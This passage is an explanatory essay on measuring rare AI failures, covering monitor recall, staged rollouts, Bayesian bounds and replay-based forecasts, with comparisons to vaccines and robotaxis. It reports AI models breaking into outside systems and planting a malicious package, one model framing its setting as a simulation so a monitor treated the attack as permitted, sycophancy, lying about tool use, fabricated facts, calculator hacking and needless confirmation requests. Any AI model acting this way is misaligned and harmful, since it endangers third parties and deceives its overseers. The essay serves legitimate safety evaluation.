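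Developers therefore plant sessions that contain known failures and count how many the monitor flags. If it flags 45 out of 50, the estimated recall is 90%, with a 95% lower bound of about 80%. A cautious developer would use 80% in the formula. The result depends on two 95% bounds, so its guaranteed confidence is only 90%.

Planted cases can make a monitor look better than it is. The people who write them can include only failures they have thought of, and may make the evidence clearer than it would be in a real session. The developer may also have tuned the monitor on similar examples. In Anthropic's April tests, the monitor then in use flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous or scheming behaviour, but only five of seven transcripts of reckless or risky behaviour from real internal use. Seven transcripts are too few to establish that the monitor does worse on real cases, though one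 would expect it to.

The choice of planted cases can also make recall look worse. A tester from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found a strategy that the monitor almost never caught. Ordinary blunders are probably much easier to catch than that strategy, although a model that conceals its behaviour might not be.

Anthropic later tested another version of its monitoring on three of the real break-ins. That version would have flagged two but probably missed the one by Mythos 5, which Anthropic considered the most concerning. Mythos 5 had described its surroundings as a simulation in its written reasoning, and this led the monitor to treat the attack as permitted. Newer monitors that block escapes from test environments caught the behaviour reliably, but Anthropic had built them after learning of these incidents, so their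 results may not carry over to a failure that nobody has seen yet.

When there are some real failures, a developer can estimate recall by having two monitors, or a monitor and a team of people, search the same sessions independently. This is capture-recapture, a method that ecologists use to count animals by marking some, releasing them and seeing how many turn up in a later catch. If one search finds a failures, the other finds b, and m are in both sets, then:

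total number of failures ≈ a × b / m

Suppose a monitor finds eight failures and a team of reviewers finds six, four of which the monitor also found. The monitor's estimated recall is four out of six, or 67%. Dividing its eight failures by that recall gives an estimated total of 12. Together the two searches found ten, which suggests that about two failures went unnoticed.

The estimate is too optimistic if both searches tend to find the same easy cases. Suppose there are ten blatant failures and ten subtle ones, and each search finds all the blatant ones and none of the subtle ones. The formula gives a total of ten and a recall of 100%, but the true recall is 50%. Two language models with similar instructions could easily miss the same failures. User complaints are a more independent check on a monitor, though they are also more likely to involve obvious failures. If neither search finds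 anything, the method gives no estimate, and the developer can rely only on planted cases.

### What users report

Users can report failures that monitoring was not set up to detect. Anthropic says its staff often hear about very strange behaviour through thumbs-down ratings, emails and social media posts. But most people who experience a problem may never report it.

Medical researchers have measured how much such reporting systems miss. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies that estimated what share of harmful drug reactions went unreported. The median was 94% overall and 85% in studies of specific serious reactions to particular drugs.

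If users likewise reported only 6% of an AI model's failures, the upper bound on the failure rate after n sessions without a report would be 3/(0.06n), or 50/n. Three million sessions without a report would then rule out only rates above one in 60,000. Users might report a larger share of startling failures, since people enjoy sharing screenshots of them, as they did when Google's AI suggested putting glue on pizza. They probably report a much smaller share of failures they don't recognise. A programmer may not notice that an agent has left a security hole, and someone whose delusions a chatbot encourages may be happy with the conversation.

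A developer that waits for complaints can miss every incident, because sometimes the person harmed isn't the user and doesn't know that an AI was involved. Anthropic's models broke into outside organisations' systems from January 2026, but the company discovered this only in July, when a similar disclosure by OpenAI prompted it to check. According to Anthropic, the two organisations it had reached by the end of that month had not detected the intrusions. The PyPI software registry had automatically removed Mythos 5's malicious package within about an hour, but Anthropic learned of the attack from its own review.

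Some business customers have agreements that stop the developer from storing their conversations, and individual users may delete theirs. If only a share v of sessions remains available, and failures are equally common in the others, the bound becomes 3/(nvcr). That assumption may not hold, because the customers with the strictest privacy requirements may include hospitals, banks and law firms, whose tasks differ from everyone else's. A developer can avoid part of the problem by scanning sessions as they happen without storing them, but it then can't reread a flagged session to check what happened, or search old sessions when it learns of a new kind of failure.

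### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

A trial can also miss a failure that is common. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, noticeably more sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks the company ran before releasing the update. The update did well on automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality. OpenAI then ran an A/B test, in which it gave a small number of users the new model and compared it with the old one. The test measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between pairs of answers, and patterns of use. On these measures, the users seemed to like the new model.

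OpenAI's expert testers also talked to the model. Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style, but none explicitly identified sycophancy as the problem. The company had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time and was researching related issues such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI gave the favourable data more weight than the testers' unease.

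The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had made it clear that something was wrong. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this failure because users often enjoy flattery. Training for the update included a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and OpenAI believes that this and other changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The A/B test then used the same kind of rating to judge the result, so a more flattering model could do better in both training and the test. OpenAI also said in its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how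 people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

OpenAI hasn't published a rate for the sycophancy, but it was probably far more common than a one-in-a-million failure. If 5% of sessions had been clearly sycophantic, a person who checked 100 sessions for sycophancy would have had a 99% chance of seeing at least one example. The A/B test probably contained many examples, but its recall for sycophancy was close to zero, so 3/(ncr) gave no useful bound at any number of sessions. A larger trial, which is a sensible response to a rare failure, would only have given OpenAI a more precise estimate of how much users liked the model.

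OpenAI decided to add tests for sycophancy to its release process. It also committed to blocking launches over problems with a model's behaviour, based on testers' judgements if necessary, even when A/B tests look good. For some releases, it planned an earlier opt-in phase in which volunteers could directly report problems that ratings alone would not reveal.

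## Expanding in stages

A developer can expand access in steps between a small trial and full release, pausing after each one to look for failures. Each step provides evidence about the next, but it also exposes more people to failures that earlier steps missed. How fast the developer can safely expand depends on how well a run of sessions without failures predicts the sessions that follow.

### How far a clean record predicts the next sessions

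Suppose the developer starts with the uniform, or flat, prior. After n clean sessions, the chance that the next m will also be clean is the average of (1 − p)^m over the failure rates p, weighted by how plausible each still is. This works out as:

(n + 1) / (n + m + 1) ≈ n / (n + m)

A model that has completed a million sessions without a failure therefore has a 50% chance of completing another million without one, and a 10% chance of reaching ten million in total. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, derived the same result for software that runs continuously. Someone with no other evidence can give the software a 50% chance of running another billion hours without failure only after seeing it run for a billion hours without failure.

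After one day without a failure in a 1% cohort, the formula gives about a 1% chance that the first day of full release will also pass without one. Other priors give higher chances. With the Jeffreys prior, the chance of doubling the failure-free record is 71% and the chance of extending it tenfold is 32%, but neither would reassure a developer that can't tolerate a failure.

In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) of NASA calculated how long it would take to test aircraft computers. A system that fails on one ten-hour flight in a billion runs for an average of about 10 billion hours, or 1.14 million years, between failures. With 10,000 copies running side by side, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Finding and fixing bugs along the way doesn't shorten this enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated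 from the bug records of six programs and found that, even in the best case, the last bug that had to be fixed would take 45,000 years to appear.

An AI service with a billion sessions a day accumulates operating experience far faster than any aircraft. A failure that occurs once in 10 billion sessions would appear about every ten days. But the service only reaches that volume at full release, so the evidence comes too late to protect the users whose sessions provide it.

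Some readers took the 1993 argument to mean that nobody could ever demonstrate a failure rate below some fixed number, such as one in 10,000. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) replied in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that they had never set such a limit. The lowest failure rate a developer can demonstrate depends on the system and the available evidence, including evidence from before the system went into use.

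### When there is reason to expect no failures

A developer may have grounds to think that a failure is impossible. It may, for example, have blocked the command that an agent would need to delete files. Suppose the odds are even that the block works, which would make the failure rate zero, or that it has a hole and the agent deletes files once in a million sessions. After n clean sessions, Bayes' theorem gives:

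probability that the rate is zero = 1 / (1 + e^(−n/1,000,000))

This probability rises from 50% to 52% after 100,000 clean sessions, 73% after a million and 95% after 3 million. If the block has a hole, a day of full release would almost certainly include a failure, so the chance of a clean day is also about 95%. With the flat prior, that chance is 0.3% after the same 3 million sessions.

The 95% figure depends on the failure rate assumed as the alternative to zero. If that rate is one in 100 million sessions, 3 million sessions without a failure raise the probability that the true rate is zero only from 50% to 51%, and a full release could still produce ten failures a day.

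It also depends on the even odds, which have to come from somewhere. One possible source is the developer's record with earlier models. Littlewood and Strigini show that if a method has succeeded n times out of n, and nothing else is known about it, the probability that it will succeed next time is:

(n + 1) / (n + 2)

Ten successful models would give 92%. This figure assumes that the new model resembles the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software. It also requires the developer to know that the ten earlier models were free of the failure.

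Even a small doubt about the prior evidence can account for most of the estimated risk. In a talk, Strigini (2025) imagined an assessor who is 90% sure that a system fails once in 10 million missions, but sees a 10% chance that the safety analysis is wrong and the system fails once in 100. The average risk is then about one in 1,000, and nearly all of it comes from the 10% doubt. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and the Fukushima nuclear plant as examples of how badly such assessments can go wrong.

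### Conservative Bayesian inference

Few developers could justify a complete prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that when there are few or no failures, assumptions made for mathematical convenience can lead to dangerously unsound conclusions.

Conservative Bayesian inference asks for much less. In its simplest form, the assessor states only P, the probability that the failure rate is zero. The method then considers every prior that agrees with P and reports the most pessimistic prediction. The worst prior turns out to put all the remaining probability on a single failure rate, p. After n clean sessions, the chance of m more is then:

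[P + (1 − P)(1 − p)^(n + m)] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − p)^n]

The method uses the p that makes this probability as small as possible. A very high p would probably have caused a failure already, and a very low one probably won't cause any in the next m sessions, so the worst value lies in between. With even odds and 3 million clean sessions, the chance of another 3 million clean sessions is at least 83%. For a billion more, the minimum falls to 51%. The worst-case p is then about one in 150 million. At that rate, 3 million sessions would almost always be clean, but a billion would produce six or seven failures on average.

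Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini (2022), in *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation*, applied this method to fleets of self-driving cars. Their paper revises *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety based on past safe operation* (2021). They use "bootstrapping" to mean that some initial confidence justifies a little operation, and if nothing goes wrong, that operation justifies more operation. Their results depend only on the ratio of future to past operation. The table shows how sure an assessor must be at the start that the failure rate is zero.

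| Future operation, relative to the clean record | Initial P for 90% confidence in no failures | For 95% confidence | For 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.04 times | 1% | 7% | 53% |
| 0.2 times | 26% | 50% | 86% |
| 1 time | 67% | 82% | 96% |
| 5 times | 84% | 92% | 98% |
| 10 times | 86% | 93% | 99% |
| 100 times | 89% | 95% | 99% |

In the upper rows, a clean record greatly reduces how confident the assessor must be at the start. Someone who thinks there is only a 50% chance that the failure rate is zero can still be 95% confident that the system will get through a further fifth of the use it has already had without a failure. In the last row, the record hardly helps, and the assessor must start out about as confident as they hope to end up.

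In one example, Bishop and colleagues start with a single test car, 80% initial confidence and a target of 90% confidence in no accidents. A month without accidents justifies three times as much driving, so three cars can run for the next month and nine for the month after. After 13 clean car-months, the nine cars can continue for another 4.3 months. A steadily growing fleet uses up its allowance faster than a fixed one. If clean driving justified five times as much further driving, a clean year would cover five more years for a fixed fleet but only about a year and a half for one growing at a constant rate from zero.

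The mathematics assumes that trips are independent, that the system and its use don't change, and that there have been no accidents so far. After a single accident, the rate can't be zero, so all the confidence that depended on that possibility is lost.

A failure rate of exactly zero is rarely believable for a language model. Bishop and colleagues suggest instead using a rate so low that it makes no practical difference over the period that matters. A popular service would need an extremely low rate to meet that standard. With a billion sessions a day, a rate of one failure in 100 billion sessions adds a 1% chance of failure on the first day, but an average of 3.65 failures over a year.

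Other studies allow for changes to the system or its setting. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020), an assessor starts with strong confidence in a self-driving car and then sees 69 million miles without a death. If the assessor is certain that a new version is no worse, it needs no further testing to support the same claim, but if the assessor is only 99% sure, it has to drive about 19 million more miles.

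*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving. In the paper's example, the assessor is 90% sure that summer is no more dangerous, and 1,000 clean winter scenarios provide about as much evidence as 120 summer ones. Beyond a certain point, more winter driving adds almost nothing, because the remaining doubt is about whether summer is more dangerous than winter. A developer that expands a release from staff to the public is in a similar position, but often has less reason to believe the new setting is no worse.

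A calculation meant to be cautious can also turn out dangerously optimistic if the records behind it lack detail. Salako and Muhammad (2026) found this in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, which considered logs that record how often a car's safety monitor failed but not whether it missed a danger or braked for no reason.

### Designing the ramp

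Software companies call a planned series of expansions a ramp. In an example from Zhao and colleagues, a new feature in Uber's app reaches 1%, 5%, 20%, 50% and then 100% of users, with one day at each stage. The table applies this schedule to an AI service with a billion sessions a day, on the assumption that no failures occur.

| Day | Share of sessions | Total sessions by the end of the day | Failure rate that had a 95% chance of appearing by then | Chance beforehand of a clean day, with a flat prior |
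|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10 million | 1 in 3.3 million | – |
| 2 | 5% | 60 million | 1 in 20 million | 17% |
| 3 | 20% | 260 million | 1 in 87 million | 23% |
| 4 | 50% | 760 million | 1 in 250 million | 34% |
| 5 | 100% | 1.76 billion | 1 in 590 million | 43% |

From the second day on, no stage has more than five times as many sessions as all the earlier stages combined. A developer that begins 92% sure that the failure is impossible can therefore be at least 95% confident that each new stage will pass without it. To have the same confidence when jumping from a 1% release straight to a day of full release, the developer would need to begin 95% sure. Expanding in stages barely lowers the confidence needed at the start. Its main benefit is that fewer people suffer if the developer is wrong.

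A developer that checks the data repeatedly as a release expands is more likely to get a false alarm. Suppose it compares the rate of a common problem, such as crashes, between the old and new models and raises an alarm whenever the difference is significant at the 5% level. If the true rates are equal, a single check gives a false alarm 5% of the time. With five evenly spaced checks, the chance of at least one false alarm rises to about 14%, and with ten it rises to about 19%.

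Checking the results repeatedly can also let a bad model pass. Suppose a developer wants to exclude a failure rate of one in a million and plans 3 million sessions. If one failure appears, it extends the trial to 4.74 million sessions, and if a second appears, to 6.3 million. Each test on its own would pass a model with a failure rate of exactly one in a million 5% of the time, but with three chances, the model will pass 9.4% of the time.

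Sequential tests allow for this. The developer chooses an acceptable failure rate and an unacceptable one, and keeps calculating how much more probable the results would be under the second. If the rates are one and ten in a million, this ratio after n sessions and k failures is:

10^k × e^(−9n/1,000,000)

The developer stops the ramp if the ratio reaches 20 and clears the model if it falls to 1/20. Two failures in the first 179,000 sessions would stop the ramp, while 333,000 sessions without a failure would clear the model. With one failure, clearing the model would take 589,000 sessions. An acceptable model has at most a 5% chance of stopping the ramp, and an unacceptable one has at most a 5% chance of being cleared, however often the developer checks the ratio.

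Zhao and colleagues use a version of this test that averages over many possible differences between the old and new software instead of assuming a single one. They found that the test raised too many false alarms when it treated each user's sessions as independent. Their correction divides users into groups, ten in their evaluation, and recalculates the result with each group left out in turn. The variation between those results gives a more realistic margin of error. In trials with hourly checks for a week, the corrected test kept false alarms below 5%.

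Stages have no standard length. Xia and colleagues report that software teams improvise it and that their procedures vary widely. Weekends and holidays make changes harder to detect, and without a randomised comparison group, a team can reliably detect only large changes, of perhaps 10% or more. Zhao and colleagues describe three kinds of schedule. The simplest moves to the next stage after a fixed time. Another continues each stage until there is enough data to detect a problem of a chosen size, and a third adjusts the rollout's speed to the results so far and the developer's tolerance for risk.

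A schedule based on data can be slow when failures are rare. To give a one-in-100-million failure a 95% chance of occurring at least once, a stage has to last 30 days at 1% but only a day and a half at 20%. The developer also needs time to find the failures that occur. If reviewers take ten weeks to read the flagged sessions, as in the monitoring example, a five-day ramp will end long before they finish.

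When a failure does appear, the developer will usually try to fix it and carry on. Littlewood and Strigini warn that this brings diminishing returns, because the most frequent faults show up first. In one military system they examined, the total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure after 40 failures, and 70 times after 130 failures. A fix can also introduce a new fault, and clean sessions from before the fix are no evidence of whether it did.

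### The cost of a late rollback

Releasing a model in small stages limits the damage from rare failures because developers take time to notice a failure and withdraw the model. With a billion sessions a day and a failure rate of one in a million, a three-day delay would result in about 3,000 failures at full release, compared with 30 if 1% of users had the model. If the developer could notice the first failure and withdraw the model immediately, there would be one failure in either case.

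A release loses much of this advantage if it moves through the stages faster than failures come to light. In the five-day ramp, if the first failure occurred early on the first day and took three days to discover, there would be 260 failures, because the second and third stages would already have begun. If it took five days, there would be 1,760.

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update reached everyone within two days, but the company took about three days to recognise the problem and another day to restore the old version. Week-long stages might have confined the update to a small group, but a small group would also have sent fewer complaints. Anthropic took about six months to discover that its models had broken into outside systems, and almost any staged release would have finished by then. A rollback can't restore deleted files or retract leaked data, and a developer that has published a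 model's weights can't recall downloaded copies.

Slow expansion can also lead to more failures if the new model is safer than the old one. Suppose the old model fails twice in a million sessions and the new one once. With a billion sessions a day, each day the new model stays at 1% results in 990 more failures than a full release would. The developer doesn't know during the expansion that the new model is safer, but it should consider the old model's failures when deciding how long to wait.

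Some harms take days or weeks to appear. A security hole does no damage until somebody exploits it, and in the 28-day ChatGPT trial, emotional dependence developed gradually. If a harm appears seven days after the session that caused it, a 1% cohort that has run for ten days has produced 100 million sessions, but only the first 30 million are old enough for the harm to have appeared. With the five-day ramp, nothing would appear until the eighth day, and by then the new model would have been used in 3.76 billion sessions. If one session in a million causes the harm, 3,760 people would already have had a harmful session, most of them without any sign of it yet.

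### Blood clots after a COVID-19 vaccine

Johnson & Johnson's single-dose COVID-19 vaccine caused a rare, delayed harm that became clear only with wider use. The company tested the vaccine in a trial of about 44,000 people, half of whom received a placebo. US regulators authorised it in late February 2021. On April 13 they recommended a pause because six women aged 18 to 48 had developed a rare combination of blood clots in the brain and low platelet counts. Americans had received more than 6.8 million doses by then, so the known rate was just under one case per million doses.

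The trial had included a similar case. In October 2020, the company paused the trial after a vaccinated 25-year-old man developed a clot in the brain, and resumed it after finding too little evidence to blame the vaccine. One case among about 22,000 vaccinated people is very hard to interpret, because it is compatible with any rate from one in 430,000 to one in 4,600 (with a 95% bound in each direction) and because such clots can have other causes.

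When the pause ended on April 23, regulators knew of 15 cases among about 8 million doses, all in women. The rate was 7 per million for women under 50 and 0.9 per million for older women. By the end of August, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention had counted 54 cases, or 3.8 per million doses. Women in their thirties had the highest rate, at 10.6 per million.

At a rate of 3.8 cases per million, the trial had only about an 8% chance of including any. The estimated rate quadrupled after the pause, probably in part because doctors had begun to look for the clots. Symptoms also tended to start a week or two after vaccination, so in early April many recently vaccinated people had not yet had time to fall ill. A developer can similarly underestimate the rate of a delayed harm if it divides its first few failures by all its sessions so far.

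The vaccine's makers and regulators also had two advantages that an AI developer may lack. European doctors had already described the same syndrome after AstraZeneca's vaccine, which uses similar technology. Patients with brain clots also go to hospital, where someone records the diagnosis.

### What 220 million robotaxi miles show

In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they cause no more deaths than human drivers. US drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to exclude a higher rate at 95% confidence. Strigini (2021) cites their illustration that 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

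Robotaxis are now approaching that distance. Waymo (2026) reported that its cars had driven more than 220 million miles without a human driver by the end of March. Compared with human drivers in the same areas, they had 94% fewer crashes that caused serious or fatal injuries, which is strong evidence about the two kinds of crash combined. Waymo's safety dashboard puts the difference at 47 crashes, which implies that its cars had about three where human drivers would have had about 50.

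The 220 million miles are much weaker evidence about deaths alone. At the national average rate, that distance would lead to about 2.4 deaths, and a fleet of average drivers would have a 9% chance of covering it without any. Even if there had been no deaths, the 95% upper bound on the death rate would be 1.36 per 100 million miles, which is above the human average. Quartz (2026) adds that the cars drive only on city roads that have been mapped in advance, so the national average may not be the right comparison.

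Prior evidence can shorten the distance the cars need to drive, as expected from the conservative method. Bishop and colleagues report that 69 million miles without a death would be enough for someone who was already 90% sure that the cars were 100 times safer than the target. Few people could have justified that much confidence before the cars had driven anywhere.

### The case for gradual release

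Developers argue that they can't find every problem in advance. Xia and colleagues describe comprehensive testing of modern software as extremely difficult and perhaps impossible, because devices, networks and connected services vary so much. Language models have even more varied uses. OpenAI calls its approach iterative deployment and argues that gradual releases help it learn from real use and give society time to adapt.

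Bishop and colleagues make the more limited argument that, although nobody can show before release that a new kind of system will be safe for its whole lifetime, a developer can sometimes justify operating it for the next few months and use that time to collect evidence for the months after. They think this approach suits machines with simple tasks in controlled places, such as a driverless truck in a mine. For cars on public roads, they recommend it only for the early period, because even an acceptably safe fleet will eventually have accidents.

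The argument is strongest for failures that a developer can survive and learn from. If an agent deletes a customer's files, the developer can compensate the customer and fix the problem before it affects a thousand others. But some failures are unacceptable even once, such as giving a terrorist the missing step in making a biological weapon. A small cohort makes such a failure less likely during the trial, but only because there are fewer sessions. If the model is capable of it, expanding in stages only postpones it, and the developer can't plan to learn from the first case. The developer can, however, look in the cohort for milder failures that might give warning.

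### Whether milder failures predict severe ones

An agent may have to bypass a permission check before it can wipe a database. Bypassing the check is a milder failure, or precursor, and because it is more common, a change in its rate takes fewer sessions to detect. If it occurs once in 10,000 sessions, detecting a doubling takes about 235,000 sessions with each model, compared with 23.5 million for a one-in-a-million failure.

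To turn this into an estimate of severe failures, the developer also needs the escalation rate, which is the share of precursors that become severe:

severe failure rate = precursor rate × escalation rate

Suppose 3 million sessions contain 300 precursors and no severe failures. The precursor rate is about one in 10,000, and by the rule of three the escalation rate is at most 3 in 300, or 1%. Multiplying them gives an upper bound of one in a million, the same bound the rule of three gives for 3 million sessions with no precursors or severe failures. The number of precursors cancels out, so counting them doesn't improve the bound unless the developer learns the escalation rate from another source.

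Deliberate tests that start from the precursor could limit the estimate of how often it escalates to the severe failure. If an agent gets round a permission check in 3,000 realistic simulations and never goes on to wipe the database, the escalation rate is at most one in 1,000, and the bound on the severe failure falls to about one in 10 million. That bound covers only failures that begin with this precursor, and an agent that already has permission to delete the database can wipe it without getting round the check.

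Precursors may also be too common to give warning. Headache was an early symptom of the clots after the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, but it was also a common side effect, so a few extra headaches per million people would have been impossible to notice.

Waymo's figures allow a rough test of how well milder events predict severe ones. Its cars had 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury and 82% fewer in which an airbag inflated. If serious crashes had fallen by the same percentage, about nine would have been expected. There were three, and a count that low would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The drop in milder crashes correctly suggested that the cars were safer, but it was smaller than the drop in serious crashes.

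A comparison of two Anthropic models is less reassuring. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 tried to get round restrictions at similar rates in internal use, but in the simulation based on the real break-ins, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82% of runs and Opus 5 in 31%. Someone judging by the milder behaviour would have expected the two models to be about equally dangerous. This is only one rough comparison, because the internal rates are imprecise and the simulation was meant to provoke harmful behaviour.

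Bishop and colleagues note the same difficulty with what the car industry calls leading indicators, such as near misses and moments when a human has to take over. Researchers still have to establish how these indicators relate to actual accidents. They can do this for crashes because serious crashes happen and are recorded. For a failure that has never happened, researchers have to estimate the escalation rate from simulations or judgement.

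## Replaying past conversations through a new model

A staged release exposes real people to every failure it reveals. A developer whose earlier model is widely used can collect some of the same evidence without exposing anyone, by giving the new model conversations that people had with the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues call this deployment simulation in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). They developed the method at OpenAI and tested it on four of the company's models.

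### How a replay works

The developer draws a random sample of user messages from recent conversations with the old model. It keeps each conversation up to and including the sampled message, and deletes the old model's reply and everything after it. The new model then writes its own reply.

An automated audit searches these replies for kinds of misbehaviour that the developer hasn't seen before, and the developer adds them to its list of known failures. For each failure on the list, the developer finalises the instructions for a grader, a language model that decides whether a reply contains that failure. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast of the failure rate after release. After release, the developer runs the same graders on real traffic to see whether the list was complete, whether each failure became more or less common as forecast, and how close the forecast rates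 were.

A replay avoids several weaknesses of a live cohort. The sample is random, so enthusiasts don't dominate it as they do an opt-in preview. The old and new models can answer the same messages, so differences in traffic don't affect the comparison. If the developer changes the model after finding a failure, it can rerun the whole sample the next day.

Each replay ends after one reply, so it mainly misses the user's reaction, such as whether flattery leads someone to confide more or a bad suggestion leads them to do something dangerous. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns in preliminary experiments and found no meaningful improvement in their estimates. But the earlier replies in each conversation still come from the old model, so a replay could miss a failure that builds up through the new model's own replies.

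The study's sample was also limited to ChatGPT conversations from people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded temporary chats, conversations with attached files, OpenAI staff, enterprise customers, the Codex coding agent, and outside software that connects to the models through OpenAI's programming interface. The forecasts can't put a limit on failures in any of the use it excluded.

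### How close the forecasts came

Williams and colleagues analysed about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4 and roughly 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All were the "Thinking" versions of these models, which reason before they answer. The graders looked for 20 behaviours. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as hate or help with violence, and most of the rest were kinds of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hadn't done.

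The typical forecast was fairly accurate. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median error was a factor of 1.5 in either direction. If the true rate were 10 per 100,000, a forecast with that error would be either 15 or 6.7. The largest errors were roughly ten times bigger.

The replays also did well at predicting whether a problem would become more or less common. Across three releases, the real rate of some kind of harmful content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. The replays predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them, while OpenAI's existing test, a set of difficult prompts that had made earlier models misbehave, did so in seven. With so few cases, the replays' true accuracy could be as low as 68%, at 95% confidence. When Williams and colleagues included smaller changes, the replays' score fell to 20 out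 of 27, compared with 16 for the difficult prompts.

However, the method did not beat the simplest forecast, which is that the new model will fail exactly as often as the old one. For GPT-5.4, the replays were more accurate on 11 of the 20 behaviours, but their average score was slightly worse. This table shows some of the best and worst results, in flagged replies per 100,000 turns.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, actual | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, actual |
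|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about the use of tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Hate | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Common behaviours carry most of the weight in the average score. The excellent forecast for lying about tools almost exactly offset the poor forecast for fabricated facts, and most of the remaining deficit came from calculator hacking.

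The comparison is a little unfair to the replays, because a forecast of no change can never warn a developer that a rate will change. Many of GPT-5.4's rates were close to GPT-5.2's, and in those cases any noise in the simulation made it less accurate than that forecast. Among the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replays were closer to the actual rate than the no-change forecast in eight. This is encouraging but not conclusive, since chance alone would produce a result at least this good about 11% of the time.

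The forecast and the outcome can also agree when both are wrong, because the same graders produce both numbers. If a grader misses half of all lies about tools, it will miss half both before and after release, and the forecast will still look accurate.

### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a minor form of cheating that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator while behaving as though it had searched for something. Williams and colleagues know of no other significant new kind of misalignment in ChatGPT traffic across these releases. They found that an audit of replayed conversations would have revealed calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 came out. This is a success for the method, although they ran the audit after the release and the behaviour was fairly common.

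The forecast of its rate in GPT-5.4 was the worst in the study. The replays predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. A small sample can't explain the gap. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it corresponds to roughly three flagged cases, and the 95% upper bound would be only 3.9 per 100,000.

To find the cause of the errors, Williams and colleagues replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations through GPT-5.4. Because the model and conversations were the same, any gap between the replayed rate and the real rate had to come mainly from the simulation. This gap explained most of the largest errors. With a perfect simulation of real conditions, the largest remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5. They suspect the gap came from the software they used to generate the replies, which differed from the version serving real users,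 and they have since fixed the problem.

A developer can run this check before a release by replaying the old model's conversations through that same model. It won't reveal every problem, because the simulation may suit the old model better than the new one. But if the old model shows some failure only a tenth as often in replay as in real use, a low forecast of that failure for the new model is unreliable.

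### Which forecasts were blind

Only the GPT-5.4 forecasts were blind. Williams and colleagues analysed the GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 releases retrospectively, when the real rates were already available.

The researchers publicly registered their first GPT-5.4 forecasts on March 6, 2026, before the model's release. They then made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on April 20. People had been using the model for weeks by then, but the researchers did not look at the measured rates until April 21. The main results use the April forecasts, which were blind but came too late to inform a decision about releasing the model.

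After seeing the outcomes, the team found two mistakes. One put GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts at 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the replays look better than they were. The other made the difficult prompts look worse than they were. With both corrected, the replays beat the difficult prompts on six of nine behaviours instead of eight, and the paper no longer treats that result as confirmatory. The replays did not significantly beat the previous model's rates in March, in April or after the corrections.

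Only four of the 13 large changes in harmful content concerned GPT-5.4. The replays got all four right, but the other nine cases were retrospective. A forum post, also called *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), attributes the 92% success rate to the GPT-5.4 study, which makes the blind evidence sound stronger than it is.

### Rates that change from week to week

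Replaying past conversations relies on people using the new model much as they used the old one. The GPT-5.2 conversations date from December 11 to January 31, and the GPT-5.4 traffic used to test the forecasts dates from March 12 to 26. The product and the subjects people asked about may have changed in between.

Williams and colleagues measured how much failure rates varied while the same model stayed in service. The rate of a typical behaviour varied more from week to week than from one model to the next. Only the largest changes tended to come with a new model. OpenAI also adjusted the models' standing instructions during these periods, so not all the variation came from users.

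These fluctuations can also distort a live cohort's results if the developer compares them with the old model's results from an earlier period. Williams and colleagues now think the most recent conversations may be a better source for forecasts than conversations from a longer period.

### Coding agents with simulated tools

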